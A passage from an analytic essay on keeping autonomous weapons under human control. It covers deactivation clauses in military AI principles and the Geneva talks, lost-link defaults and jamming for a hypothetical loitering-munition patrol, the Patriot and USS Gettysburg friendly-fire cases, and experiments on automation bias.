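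Several governments have already accepted some duty to be able to switch off military AI. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, including that its systems must be "governable". Engineers are to build in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. NATO adopted a close variant in 2021. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched by the United States in 2023 and endorsed by more than fifty states, gives deactivation as an example of a suitable safeguard. The American directive on autonomy in weapons also calls for interfaces that give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating a system's functions.

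The principles and the declaration provide for deactivation only when a system shows *unintended behaviour*. A munition that attacks an enemy frigate half an hour after a ceasefire, or a ship whose crew has surrendered, is behaving as its designers and commander intended. A link installed so that people can shut down a malfunctioning weapon would also let them stop it in those cases. But a manufacturer might try to satisfy the American principle with software that detects faults and shuts the weapon down by itself, which would give no one the power to stop a weapon that was working properly. The advisory board that proposed the principle in 2019 explicitly allowed for "human or automated" disengagement, and the Pentagon's final wording doesn't settle whether automated disengagement is enough.

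China addresses termination more directly. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five characteristics: the weapon is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in its task, nobody can terminate it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn and expand its capabilities beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, as the wording suggests, the prohibition covers very little. Nobody could terminate twelve munitions without receivers, but the prohibition would not cover them because they search only for one radar signal and their target description never changes.

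### The Geneva text

The most detailed international wording on deactivation comes from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In those talks, a Group of Governmental Experts spent three years negotiating the elements of a possible agreement. The group defines "lethal autonomous weapon system" much more broadly than the French Committee does, to include weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if a person has set the target parameters.

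The patrol falls within the definition. During the final session in September 2026, the chair recorded the understanding that a weapon remains within the definition if people give it only a class of targets and it determines which objects to attack. A particular formation that people have themselves identified is different, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, which isn't an official record. This distinction is close to the American one between a category of ships and a specific group.

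Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December, states should ensure that people can deactivate these weapons "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapons contain mechanisms for destroying, deactivating or neutralising themselves. Because of the "and/or", either measure is enough. Munitions that nobody could contact but that disarmed themselves at a set time would satisfy the clause, just as a scattered mine with a timer satisfies the 1996 protocol to the same convention. So would weapons with only a recall link. The draft doesn't define "timely", but the natural test is whether the deactivation takes effect before impact.

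The deactivation clause belongs to a list of measures that would also place each weapon under a responsible chain of command, limit its targets, duration, area and number of attacks, and prevent it from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention. The measures are worded with "should", so they would remain guidance even if every state accepted them.

The text then changed considerably. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a new rolling text in June 2026 and draft final reports in July and on 3 September. The group's chair later told diplomats preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

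It is unclear whether the clause on deactivation survived. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the main losses, including references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability and traceability. Deactivation isn't on the list, which is some evidence that the clause survived, though the organisation may have thought other cuts more important. Losing the references to design would matter here either way, because a navy can't add a receiver to a munition already in the air, so a duty to be able to deactivate it has to bind the people who design and buy it.

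Some governments also interpret the agreed text narrowly. Türkiye put on record that it did not read the references to control and human judgement as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. This reservation is compatible with revocation, which requires only that a person can step in. But a government could cite it to defend a weapon that stops accepting commands once its final run begins. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control was important but that states should decide its forms and methods, which would leave each government free to do without a stop signal.

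The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report, describes the September text as non-binding and notes that Washington had sought flexibility over how people exercise their judgement. The review conference then had to decide what to do with the text, and on 21 November, after a night of negotiations, the member states agreed to work for two more years on an international instrument. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

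The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that nearly 100 countries had wanted a binding treaty and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The experts may still recommend a binding protocol, a path that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called "still open" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate such a protocol, and noted that in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

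If the deactivation clause is still in the text, changing "and/or" to "and" would require every weapon the clause covers to have both a way for people to stop it and a way to stop itself. Munitions designed to fly without a radio link would not meet this requirement. The convention works by consensus, so a single government that wants to keep these munitions can block the change.

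## What the weapon does when communication is lost

An enemy with a strong transmitter can jam even a well-designed stop signal. If the signal never reaches the munition, it keeps searching and attacking with the permission it had at launch.

Russian and Ukrainian troops jam radio so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. This makes autonomous weapons attractive because they can fly without a control link. Flying without a link also avoids giving away where the operator is. But the same jamming stops commanders from recalling autonomous weapons.

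Links fail for other reasons too. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports that the Hornet, an attack drone linked to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, can lose the connection in a steep dive. In November 2026, Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, relayed an Axios report that every mission using Starshield, a SpaceX satellite service, had failed after three days of new speed restrictions. A munition's receiver detects the same loss of signal whether an enemy is jamming, a supplier has changed its settings or the operator's ship has sunk. Somebody therefore has to choose before launch what the munition will do when the signal is lost, which is called its lost-link default.

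### Permission that lasts and permission that lapses

A lasting permission stays in force until a message ends it, while a lapsing permission expires unless a message renews it. While the link works, the operator can hardly notice the difference.

The US Air Force faced this choice with its nuclear bombers in the 1950s. It feared that warning of a Soviet attack, and a decision on how to respond, would come too late to save the bombers on the ground. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, a top-secret 1958 paper to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes the Air Force's solution, called "Fail Safe". The bombers would take off on an alert and fly towards their targets, but crews would turn for home at a set point unless they had received a "go" word. The chief of staff pointed out that nobody could turn missiles back if the alert proved false.

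In tests, the "go" word reached 95% of the aircraft, so about five in 100 bombers would have gone home even though the president had ordered an attack. If the Air Force had instead told crews to carry on unless recalled, and the recall had been equally reliable, about five would have flown on to the Soviet Union after a false alarm. The default determines which mistake a radio failure causes, not how often the radios fail. For nuclear bombers, turning back is clearly the better default. A ship's gun that defends against missiles should probably keep firing when contact is lost, since failing to fire may kill the crew. The sea patrol falls somewhere in between, because a frigate that escapes may be found again later, but sinking a neutral ship is irreversible.

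The bomber system relied heavily on the crews. Burr (2010) cites a former B-52 pilot's recollection that no electronic lock stopped a crew from arming and dropping its bombs. Software can enforce a munition's limits more strictly. But while a bomber needed its message only once, a munition that hunts for two hours needs its permission renewed throughout, because the commander's information may be wrong an hour later.

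### Six outages on the sea patrol

Suppose the enemy jams the patrol six times for five minutes each, 30 minutes in all. While the link works, the operator's console renews the munitions' permission every second. If permission lapses after 60 seconds of silence, the munitions lose the last four minutes of each outage, or 24 of their 120 minutes. If permission lasts, they lose nothing, but a counter-order sent at the start of an outage arrives five minutes late. A munition flies 15 km in that time, three quarters of the width of the box. (The patrol's speed is on the high side. By its maker's figures, Russia's Kub-10ME loitering munition cruises at about 120 km/h, according to UA.News' *The Russians have begun using a new Kub-10ME kamikaze drone* (2026), and would cover 10 km.)

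| Permission lapses after | Patrol time without permission to attack | Longest wait before a munition stops | Distance flown in that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 29 minutes | 10 seconds | 0.5 km |
| 60 seconds | 24 minutes | 1 minute | 3 km |
| 3 minutes | 12 minutes | 3 minutes | 9 km |
| Never | None | 5 minutes | 15 km |

Each extra minute on the timer gives the patrol six more minutes of useful time, but it also lets a munition continue for up to a minute longer after the commander wants it to stop. The five-minute limit in the last row applies only if the enemy stops jamming. If jamming starts at half past ten and continues, a lasting permission stays in force until noon, and each munition can fly another 270 km.

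The 24 minutes may also overstate or understate the effect of lost communication. Munitions without permission to attack can still search and follow what they find, and a frigate takes about 22 minutes to cross the box, so a pause of four minutes may only delay an attack. But enemy captains will switch on their jammers when a munition comes near, rather than at random times, so the minutes lost will be those when there was something to attack.

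The timer also has to apply to attacks already under way. Otherwise, a munition that starts its 40-second final run 59 seconds into an outage would hit a ship 39 seconds after its permission ended.

### Continue, hold fire, return, land or self-destruct

A munition that continues as before after losing communication has a lasting permission, with the risks just described. Letting it continue only an attack on a target that a person has already chosen is much safer, as with a shell or a fire-and-forget missile.

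If the munition holds fire, it keeps flying and recording but attacks nothing. The enemy can then protect its ships by jamming, and a convoy that relies on the patrol loses its cover. But if the default is simple, the operator can still work out from the settings and a clock what the munitions are doing while the link is down. A rule under which some munitions hold fire and others continue, depending on what their sensors detect, might lose fewer attacks, but the operator would have to guess which munitions were still attacking.

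A munition must navigate to return home, and Russian jamming in Ukraine disrupts satellite navigation along with control links. A return can also fail without jamming. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout drone helicopter lost its link on a test flight in Maryland, and a software fault kept it from flying home as programmed. It strayed into the restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control. An armed munition that approaches its own fleet without answering calls also looks a lot like an attack, and the enemy may follow it to the ship that launched it.

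Landing makes more sense over land than at sea, where it means dropping the munition in the water. But landing leaves a live warhead where civilians may find it, and the enemy may capture the weapon. Ukrainian specialists used an unencrypted computer found in recovered drones to learn how some Russian drones pick targets.

Self-destruction keeps the weapon out of enemy hands, but it lets the enemy destroy the whole patrol by jamming its radio link. If the munitions blew themselves up after four minutes of silence, a five-minute outage would destroy all twelve. Designers can combine these defaults, for example by having a munition hold fire after one minute, keep searching, and drop into the sea at noon if the link has not returned.

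The US directive on autonomy in weapons has no separate rule for lost communication links. The Department of Defense lists degraded communications and jamming among the possible causes of a "failure", but the directive requires a weapon to stop or ask the operator only when it can't finish an attack within its limits. Losing the link doesn't by itself put the weapon outside those limits, so it may go on attacking.

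The omission also affects the defensive weapons that the directive exempts from senior review because an operator supervises them. A weapon counts as supervised if its *design* lets operators intervene before it does unacceptable damage. If an enemy jams the link, the operators can no longer intervene, but the weapon remains exempt.

### Getting permission back

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposes that a weapon's permissions shrink at once when something they depend on fails, but do not widen again merely because the signal has improved. If the munitions' permission to attack had lapsed, for example, a two-second return of the link would not be enough for them to resume attacking. To regain a permission, the weapon would need good readings that persist for some time, confirmation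 from an independent source, fresh input from the operator, or a combination that suits the mission. The principle covers sensors and satellite navigation as well as the data link.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees may turn the heating on at 19 and off at 21, because with a single threshold it would keep switching on and off. A weapon that gains and loses permission to attack at a single threshold has a worse problem, because the enemy can influence the readings. The enemy could use jamming to keep the munitions harmless while its own frigates cross the box, then stop jamming just as a neutral ship with the same type of radar sails in.

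For the patrol, requiring fresh input from the operator seems right. A restored link doesn't show that the order still stands, because the government may have agreed to a ceasefire during the outage, and the counter-order may be the next message in the queue. If the operator takes one minute after each outage to check the situation and renew permission, the patrol loses 30 minutes, a quarter of its time, instead of 24.

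Oktenli would also end a restored permission if the target track or software version it was based on changes before the attack. He wants testers to jam weapons and plot what each one is permitted to do over time. American test rules already call for trials under electronic attack, but he finds that they don't yet make this plot a standard measurement.

His principle makes it harder for an enemy to switch a weapon's permission on, but it doesn't stop the enemy from switching it off, and it makes each interruption last longer. An operator who has to renew twelve permissions after every brief loss of communication may also start renewing them without checking.

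### Lost links in Ukraine

Most of the onboard targeting documented in Ukraine is the narrow kind of "continue". An operator finds and marks a target on the video feed, and software steers the drone the rest of the way even if the link drops. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, says this "target lock" is useful because operators often lose the signal shortly before impact. He adds that people still play a substantial part in every system now in the field. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. In its tests that month, drones had to lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls.

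In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian air bases in trucks and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* reports Ukraine's claim that some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route with the help of AI, and detonated automatically when they detected a target. If so, those drones started attacks after losing contact, rather than only finishing attacks an operator had begun. But people had planned the route, and it led to military air bases, where a drone is less likely to encounter a civilian object than in a city.

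On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone with no radio link to an operator exploded in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian officers and specialists told the *New York Times* that its software had chosen the target on arrival, probably propane tanks at a petrol station, but that the drone had hit a building instead. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) calls the drone fully autonomous. That label fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon but not the French idea of full autonomy, since nobody has reported that the drone could rewrite its own rules.

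Accounts of the attack differ on how much people decided. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the operators aimed the drone at a particular petrol station, so the software chose only among the objects there. Hindustan Times reports that they sent it to an area without designating a target. The evidence that the software chose at all is good but partly indirect. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone without control antennas might be following a programmed route. The code that listed objects to attack is much stronger evidence, but Rzeczpospolita and The Insider both say the computers were found in other Russian drones, so the conclusion about this one rests partly on its similarity to them.

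This drone never had a communication link, so it had no lost-link default. By design, its permission lasted from launch to impact. A link might not have saved the three people, because the drone apparently failed to steer around a building, and an operator would have had to spot this in the last seconds.

Ukraine has tested something similar. Its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that a fully autonomous system had attacked fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea without killing any civilians, according to *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, a report by Ukraine's Censor.net. Nobody outside the Ukrainian government seems to have confirmed this. The analyst Rob Lee, cited in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), says that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors. An expert in UNN's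 *Without GPS and constant communication* worries that an error during 200 km of flying alone could endanger civilians or the drone's own side.

Far less is public about weapons that hold fire or turn back when the link drops, perhaps because a drone that doesn't attack is less likely to be reported. The war also shows that there are ways to deal with jamming besides autonomy. Russia was the first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, and it also has drones that relay one another's signals.

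### Does the rule let an enemy disarm the weapon?

De Boisboissel would have autonomous mode switch itself off when the transmitter or receiver is faulty. This rule makes sense only if it covers every loss of the link, including jamming. A jammed receiver isn't faulty, so a literal reading would exclude jamming, but jamming interrupts the constant communication he requires just as a broken antenna does.

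One objection to this rule is that the enemy can stop the munitions by jamming them instead of shooting them down. A jammer running from ten o'clock until noon would make all twelve circle until they fell into the sea, without attacking anything. Worse, the rule takes autonomous mode away when communication is lost, which is when the patrol needs it.

In reply to a similar objection, Oktenli argues that a weapon with full permission hasn't defeated the jamming and is only acting on worse evidence. This is convincing when the enemy has disrupted navigation or sensors, because the munition may no longer be inside its box, but less so when only the data link is down. The munition can then detect the named radar signal as well as before and lacks only news from its commander. Oktenli would also let weapons go on attacking some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed. So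 the case for de Boisboissel's rule has to rest on the news the munition could miss, such as a ceasefire, a surrender, or the discovery that the munitions are attacking the wrong ships.

The ceasefire is a weaker reason here than it was for having a stop signal. Once both governments have agreed to stop fighting, the enemy wants the recall to arrive and has good reason to turn off its jammers, though some of its crews may hear of the agreement late. A captain who wants to surrender can also turn off the jammers. But a neutral ship that the munitions have mistaken for an enemy frigate has no control over the jamming, and its crew may not know they are a target.

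The rule causes few problems for a gun that a crew controls by cable from the same ship. It is too strict for a munition seconds away from a target that a person has picked, because ending the attack would waste the weapon and protect almost nobody. It is close to right for munitions that choose their own targets over two hours, but it should allow a short grace period, which the commander writes into the employment framework. Three minutes might be defensible in waters that everyone else has left, but even 60 seconds is long in a busy strait, since a munition could complete its final run against the wrong ship in that time. A navy that must keep the patrol going despite jamming could have the munitions relay one another's signals, or keep a crewed ship close enough to take over.

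## Whether human supervisors intervene in time

Even when the link works and there is enough time before impact, a person still has to decide to stop the munition. Armed forces have supervised automated weapons for decades, mostly in air defence, and some of their worst accidents with these weapons happened while somebody was in a position to prevent them. In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) objects that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no minimum standard for the quality of the human's involvement. The phrase covers an operator who approves whatever appears on the screen as well as one who checks it.

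### Automation bias and situational awareness

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) quotes Army researchers who call it "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". It leads people to follow a machine's wrong advice when other evidence contradicts it, and to miss problems the machine hasn't flagged. In the sea patrol, an operator with automation bias might let a munition dive on a ferry because the console labels the ship a frigate, even though the video shows rows of cabin windows.

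*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that people who only monitor a machine tend to lose situational awareness, their grasp of what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot air defence system on and off for more than 35 years. An American general described the monitoring job to his laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley found that people who monitor are slower to notice abnormal events and take longer to respond.

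The two problems reinforce each other. An operator who has lost track of the surroundings has nothing to check the display against, so accepting what it shows can feel like the only reasonable choice.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, a ground-based defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles, needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless someone stops it. Its designers took the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else it could hit. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. When the army fielded it in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode, but confidence in the mode grew after the 1991 Gulf War. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on the mode, but the warning had little effect.

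In March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and so would threaten the battery. Friendly aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder that answers an electronic challenge, but the battery received no answer. According to Scharre, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode. The operator accepted the classification and authorised the launch.

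The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. It criticised the very broad criteria by which the computer recognised anti-radiation missiles, and training that had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The US Army's investigation faulted a culture of "trusting the system without question". The software made the original mistake, and the person who was there to catch it approved the attack. But it would be harsh to blame automation bias alone, because the crew believed that a missile was coming for them and their one independent check seemed to agree with the display.

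After the Tornado incident, commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing, which gave people a second look at each target. On 2 April, a Patriot radar reported an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. In Hawley's account, the tactical director, who coordinated the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley thinks the missile's seeker looked for the nonexistent target and found the aircraft instead.

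Scharre gives essentially the same account of the order and the launch, but he isn't an independent source, since he consulted Hawley and cites their correspondence. They differ on one detail, which is that Scharre says the operator brought the system to ready, while Hawley says the tactical director ordered subordinate batteries to do so. Hawley's version is probably better because he studied the shootdowns for the army. The army's board of inquiry also offers some support. It recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to *terminate* the engagement, which would be an odd charge if he had deliberately ordered it.

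In this case, a human order launched the missile, though the machine had supplied the false track. The tactical director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Psychologists call this mode confusion, in which a person gives a command that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. The design made this mistake easy because the same words, "bring your launchers to ready", meant "prepare" in semi-automatic mode and "fire" in automatic mode. Commanders had introduced the standby rule as a safeguard, but it made a cautious-sounding order the last step before a launch.

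An operator could still have aborted the missile in flight, and the board thought there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this judgment hindsight bias and considers the reprimand unwarranted, because the crews had done what the army trained them to do. He doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18. His objection to the reprimand seems right, but if trained crews can't reasonably be expected to press the abort button in such a case, the button offers little protection.

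### What changed afterwards

The Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, first responded by barring them from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval, so the Patriots were effectively out of the war, though by luck no more missiles came.

The army later added more oversight to the firing process, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Scharre reports in a footnote that the army has since corrected the problems. Hawley, writing a year later, disagrees. He reports that courses were not substantially longer and that crew members still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. He adds that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.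 Hawley's account deserves more weight because he had seen the training and tests, though both works are about a decade old.

The two shootdowns made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, a rate army investigators called unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties through skies covered by 60 batteries, so the chance of a mistake on any one flight was tiny. The 18% matters more to a commander deciding whether to trust a launch, because the millions of times a Patriot correctly ignored a friendly aircraft don't make the next target it selects any more likely to be an enemy.

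### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s that were coming in to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed one jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the aircraft for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had attacked the carrier's group earlier that night.

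The Gettysburg's captain decided to fire, and the ship's missiles didn't select their own targets. Investigators put most of the blame on him, calling the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", as Breaking Defense (2025) reports. They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists repeated failures of IFF and of Link 16, the data network that shares aircraft positions between ships and planes. The crew members on duty didn't know that IFF was down. Part of the ship's radar coverage had also been off for a helicopter landing until shortly before the engagement.

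The crew's own equipment had failed, so they received no answer from the aircraft and took this as a sign that it might be hostile. Something similar happened with the Tornado, whose transponder may not have been working. When a console shows only "no response", the operator cannot tell whether the aircraft is hostile or equipment has failed.

People outside the ship could also have intervened. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a military lawyer with the strike group noticed signs of friendly aircraft where the display had shown a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight for the strike group, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg had fired both missiles within about a minute, so even an immediate order might have prevented only the second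 shot. But the crew had also targeted a third F/A-18, and nobody could have been sure at the time that they wouldn't fire on it.

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a Station HYPO essay by Kevin Eyer, explains the arrangement behind this. Eyer is a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of the same type. Under "command by negation", the air defence commander acts without asking permission, and the admiral or the battle watch captain can verbally stop any action. The relationship is the same as that between an operator and a supervised autonomous weapon, except that people fill both roles. Eyer wrote before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources, so his details of the night are less certain. He reports that somebody on the carrier did announce over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

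The Navy reached similar conclusions. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser Gettysburg didn't speak up firmly when something looked wrong. The ship had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Most of these faults were human, although several would have done less harm if the equipment had worked.

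In March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in what US Central Command called an apparent friendly fire incident, according to NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives*. All six crew members survived. The case may prove relevant here, but early reports don't establish which air defence system fired, who approved the shots or how automated the process was.

People also make such mistakes without automation. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls a night and day of fighting in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised them to fire, and two American Rangers were wounded. Compared with the Patriot cases, his account shows that replacing a machine's classification with reports from trusted soldiers doesn't remove the risk that everyone will make the same mistake. Ramos still wants people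 to make lethal decisions in close combat, with software pointing out contradictions in the evidence.

### What experiments have found

Accidents show that supervisors can fail, but not how much the machine contributes to the failure. Experiments can isolate the machine's effect because researchers can give machine advice to some people and not others, or control when the advice is wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task of identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants received suggestions attributed to an AI, and others received suggestions attributed to a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The task's difficulty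 and the researchers' description of the AI's quality also affected how much participants relied on it. The participants were members of the public, not soldiers, but the pattern is worrying for armies because a short introductory course could turn recruits who distrust a machine into operators who trust it too readily.

In two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), more than 500 people played drone operators. Participants saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then said from memory which group one of them belonged to. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants switched to its view in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

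The participants had some excuse for deferring to the robot. They saw each image only briefly, and nobody told them that the robot was guessing. People who are unsure often have good reason to defer to an adviser they believe is competent. But an operator in combat also has poor information and no sure way to tell when the software has gone wrong, so the experiment reproduces a real difficulty. It also shows that asking people for their own judgement first doesn't stop them from deferring when the machine then gives a different answer.

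Both experiments asked people to make a choice. Neither tested an operator who watches a weapon attack and must step in to stop it. That job is probably harder, because a supervised autonomous weapon goes ahead while its supervisor hesitates.

### When the override is the mistake

Some interventions save lives. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five approaching American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought that nobody would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction. He was right, and the satellites had in fact registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Petrov used knowledge about war that was not built into the warning system. He was also in an easier position than the operator of an autonomous weapon, because the system could only warn, and people would have to order any attack.

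The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, by the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp, uses the same incident to argue that people must be able to re-enter the decisions of autonomous weapons. Jensen and Sharp expect states to field such weapons because they process information faster and more accurately than people do. But those strengths will make people doubt themselves when they disagree with a machine, and the doubt will grow as the machines improve. Operators will also get less practice at correcting errors, since a weapon that is nearly always right will seldom make one.

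They also point out that a person might override a weapon wrongly, by stopping a lawful attack or redirecting the weapon so that it causes more harm. Scharre offers the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as an example of people trusting automation too little. The comparison is loose, since the autopilot had disconnected by itself before the pilots stalled the aircraft. The Patriot order of 2 April is a closer example. An officer intervened to prepare for a threat, misunderstood what his order would do, and set off the launch.

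The harm from wrong overrides depends on how often they occur and how bad each one is. Suppose that the sea patrol's munitions make 1,000 final runs over many missions, and that 990 are against the right kind of ship. The operator aborts eight of the ten mistaken runs, but also wrongly aborts 5% of the others, or about 50. About six in seven aborts are then mistakes. The operator still does more good than harm if attacking a wrong ship is more than about six times as bad as sparing a right one, which is easy to accept for the patrol.

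The same figures would be disastrous for a ship's missile defences. The operator would save eight friendly aircraft but let 50 missiles through, and a single missile can kill dozens of sailors. The case for a human veto is therefore much weaker here.

Jensen and Sharp want states to hold people responsible for wrongful interventions, but not for justified ones that turn out badly. The distinction is fair, but it will be hard to apply when the decision took 15 seconds. An operator who fears punishment for a wrong abort, and expects none for trusting the machine, has one more reason to do nothing. The Patriot board instead recommended punishment for a failure to intervene. A commander who wants honest judgement has to treat both errors alike, and assess each by what the operator could have known at the time.

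### Training, fewer weapons and better alerts

Hawley thinks that crews need to accept that the system can fail, and learn when to trust it and when to look harder through hands-on practice with difficult cases. The army's training before 2003 relied too much on "rote drills", which prepared crews for situations in which they were least likely to have to intervene. His reports from later Patriot tests suggest that adding a few past accidents to a course mainly helps crews handle repeats of those accidents. TWZ reports that the US Navy has started 15 training initiatives since the Gettysburg incident, but an official's list of initiatives is not evidence that crews now perform better.

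Reducing the number of weapons per operator has better experimental support. In a 2007 study, Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent targets. The participants coped with 8 or 12 missiles, but with 16 their performance and situational awareness declined significantly. The researchers suggested that performance suffers once operators are busy more than 70% of the time.

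Whether one operator can manage twelve munitions depends less on the total than on how many attack at once. If two start their final runs together, then with the times assumed earlier, the operator notices problems with both after 10 seconds and needs 15 seconds to judge each. The second judgement ends at 40 seconds, just as that munition hits. The commander could order the munitions to start their final runs at least 15 seconds apart, so that one person could judge each in turn. This would give up some of the value of a massed attack, in which several munitions arrive together to overwhelm a ship's defences.

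Alerts are less certain to help. An alarm that IFF had failed might have made the Gettysburg's crew more cautious, and the Navy says it has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the ships' combat system. But operators can only absorb so many warnings. Scharre recounts that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, staff faced about 2,000 alarms and took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open. Eyer's essay describes a different problem on the Gettysburg, where one operator had identified the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the message got stuck in the computer.

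For the patrol, the most useful alert would appear rarely and give the operator a reason to doubt the machine, for example when a ship emits the named radar signal but its transponder identifies it as a ferry. The console should also show what an order will do in the current mode. If the tactical director's screen in 2003 had shown that "ready" meant "fire", he would have known what his order would do before he gave it.

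## Counter-orders: who may give them and which one prevails

A counter-order cancels or changes an earlier order. It can leave the munitions in autonomous mode and change only the type of target, the area or the time. For example, if new intelligence places the enemy frigates farther east, the commander may want to move the search rather than stop it.

Suppose at 10:40 the commander of the sea patrol moves the box 10 km east. The munitions stay in autonomous mode and may soon attack ships that nobody considered at launch. Revocation can only reduce what a munition may attack, but a counter-order can also add to it, so a mistaken or forged counter-order can do more harm.

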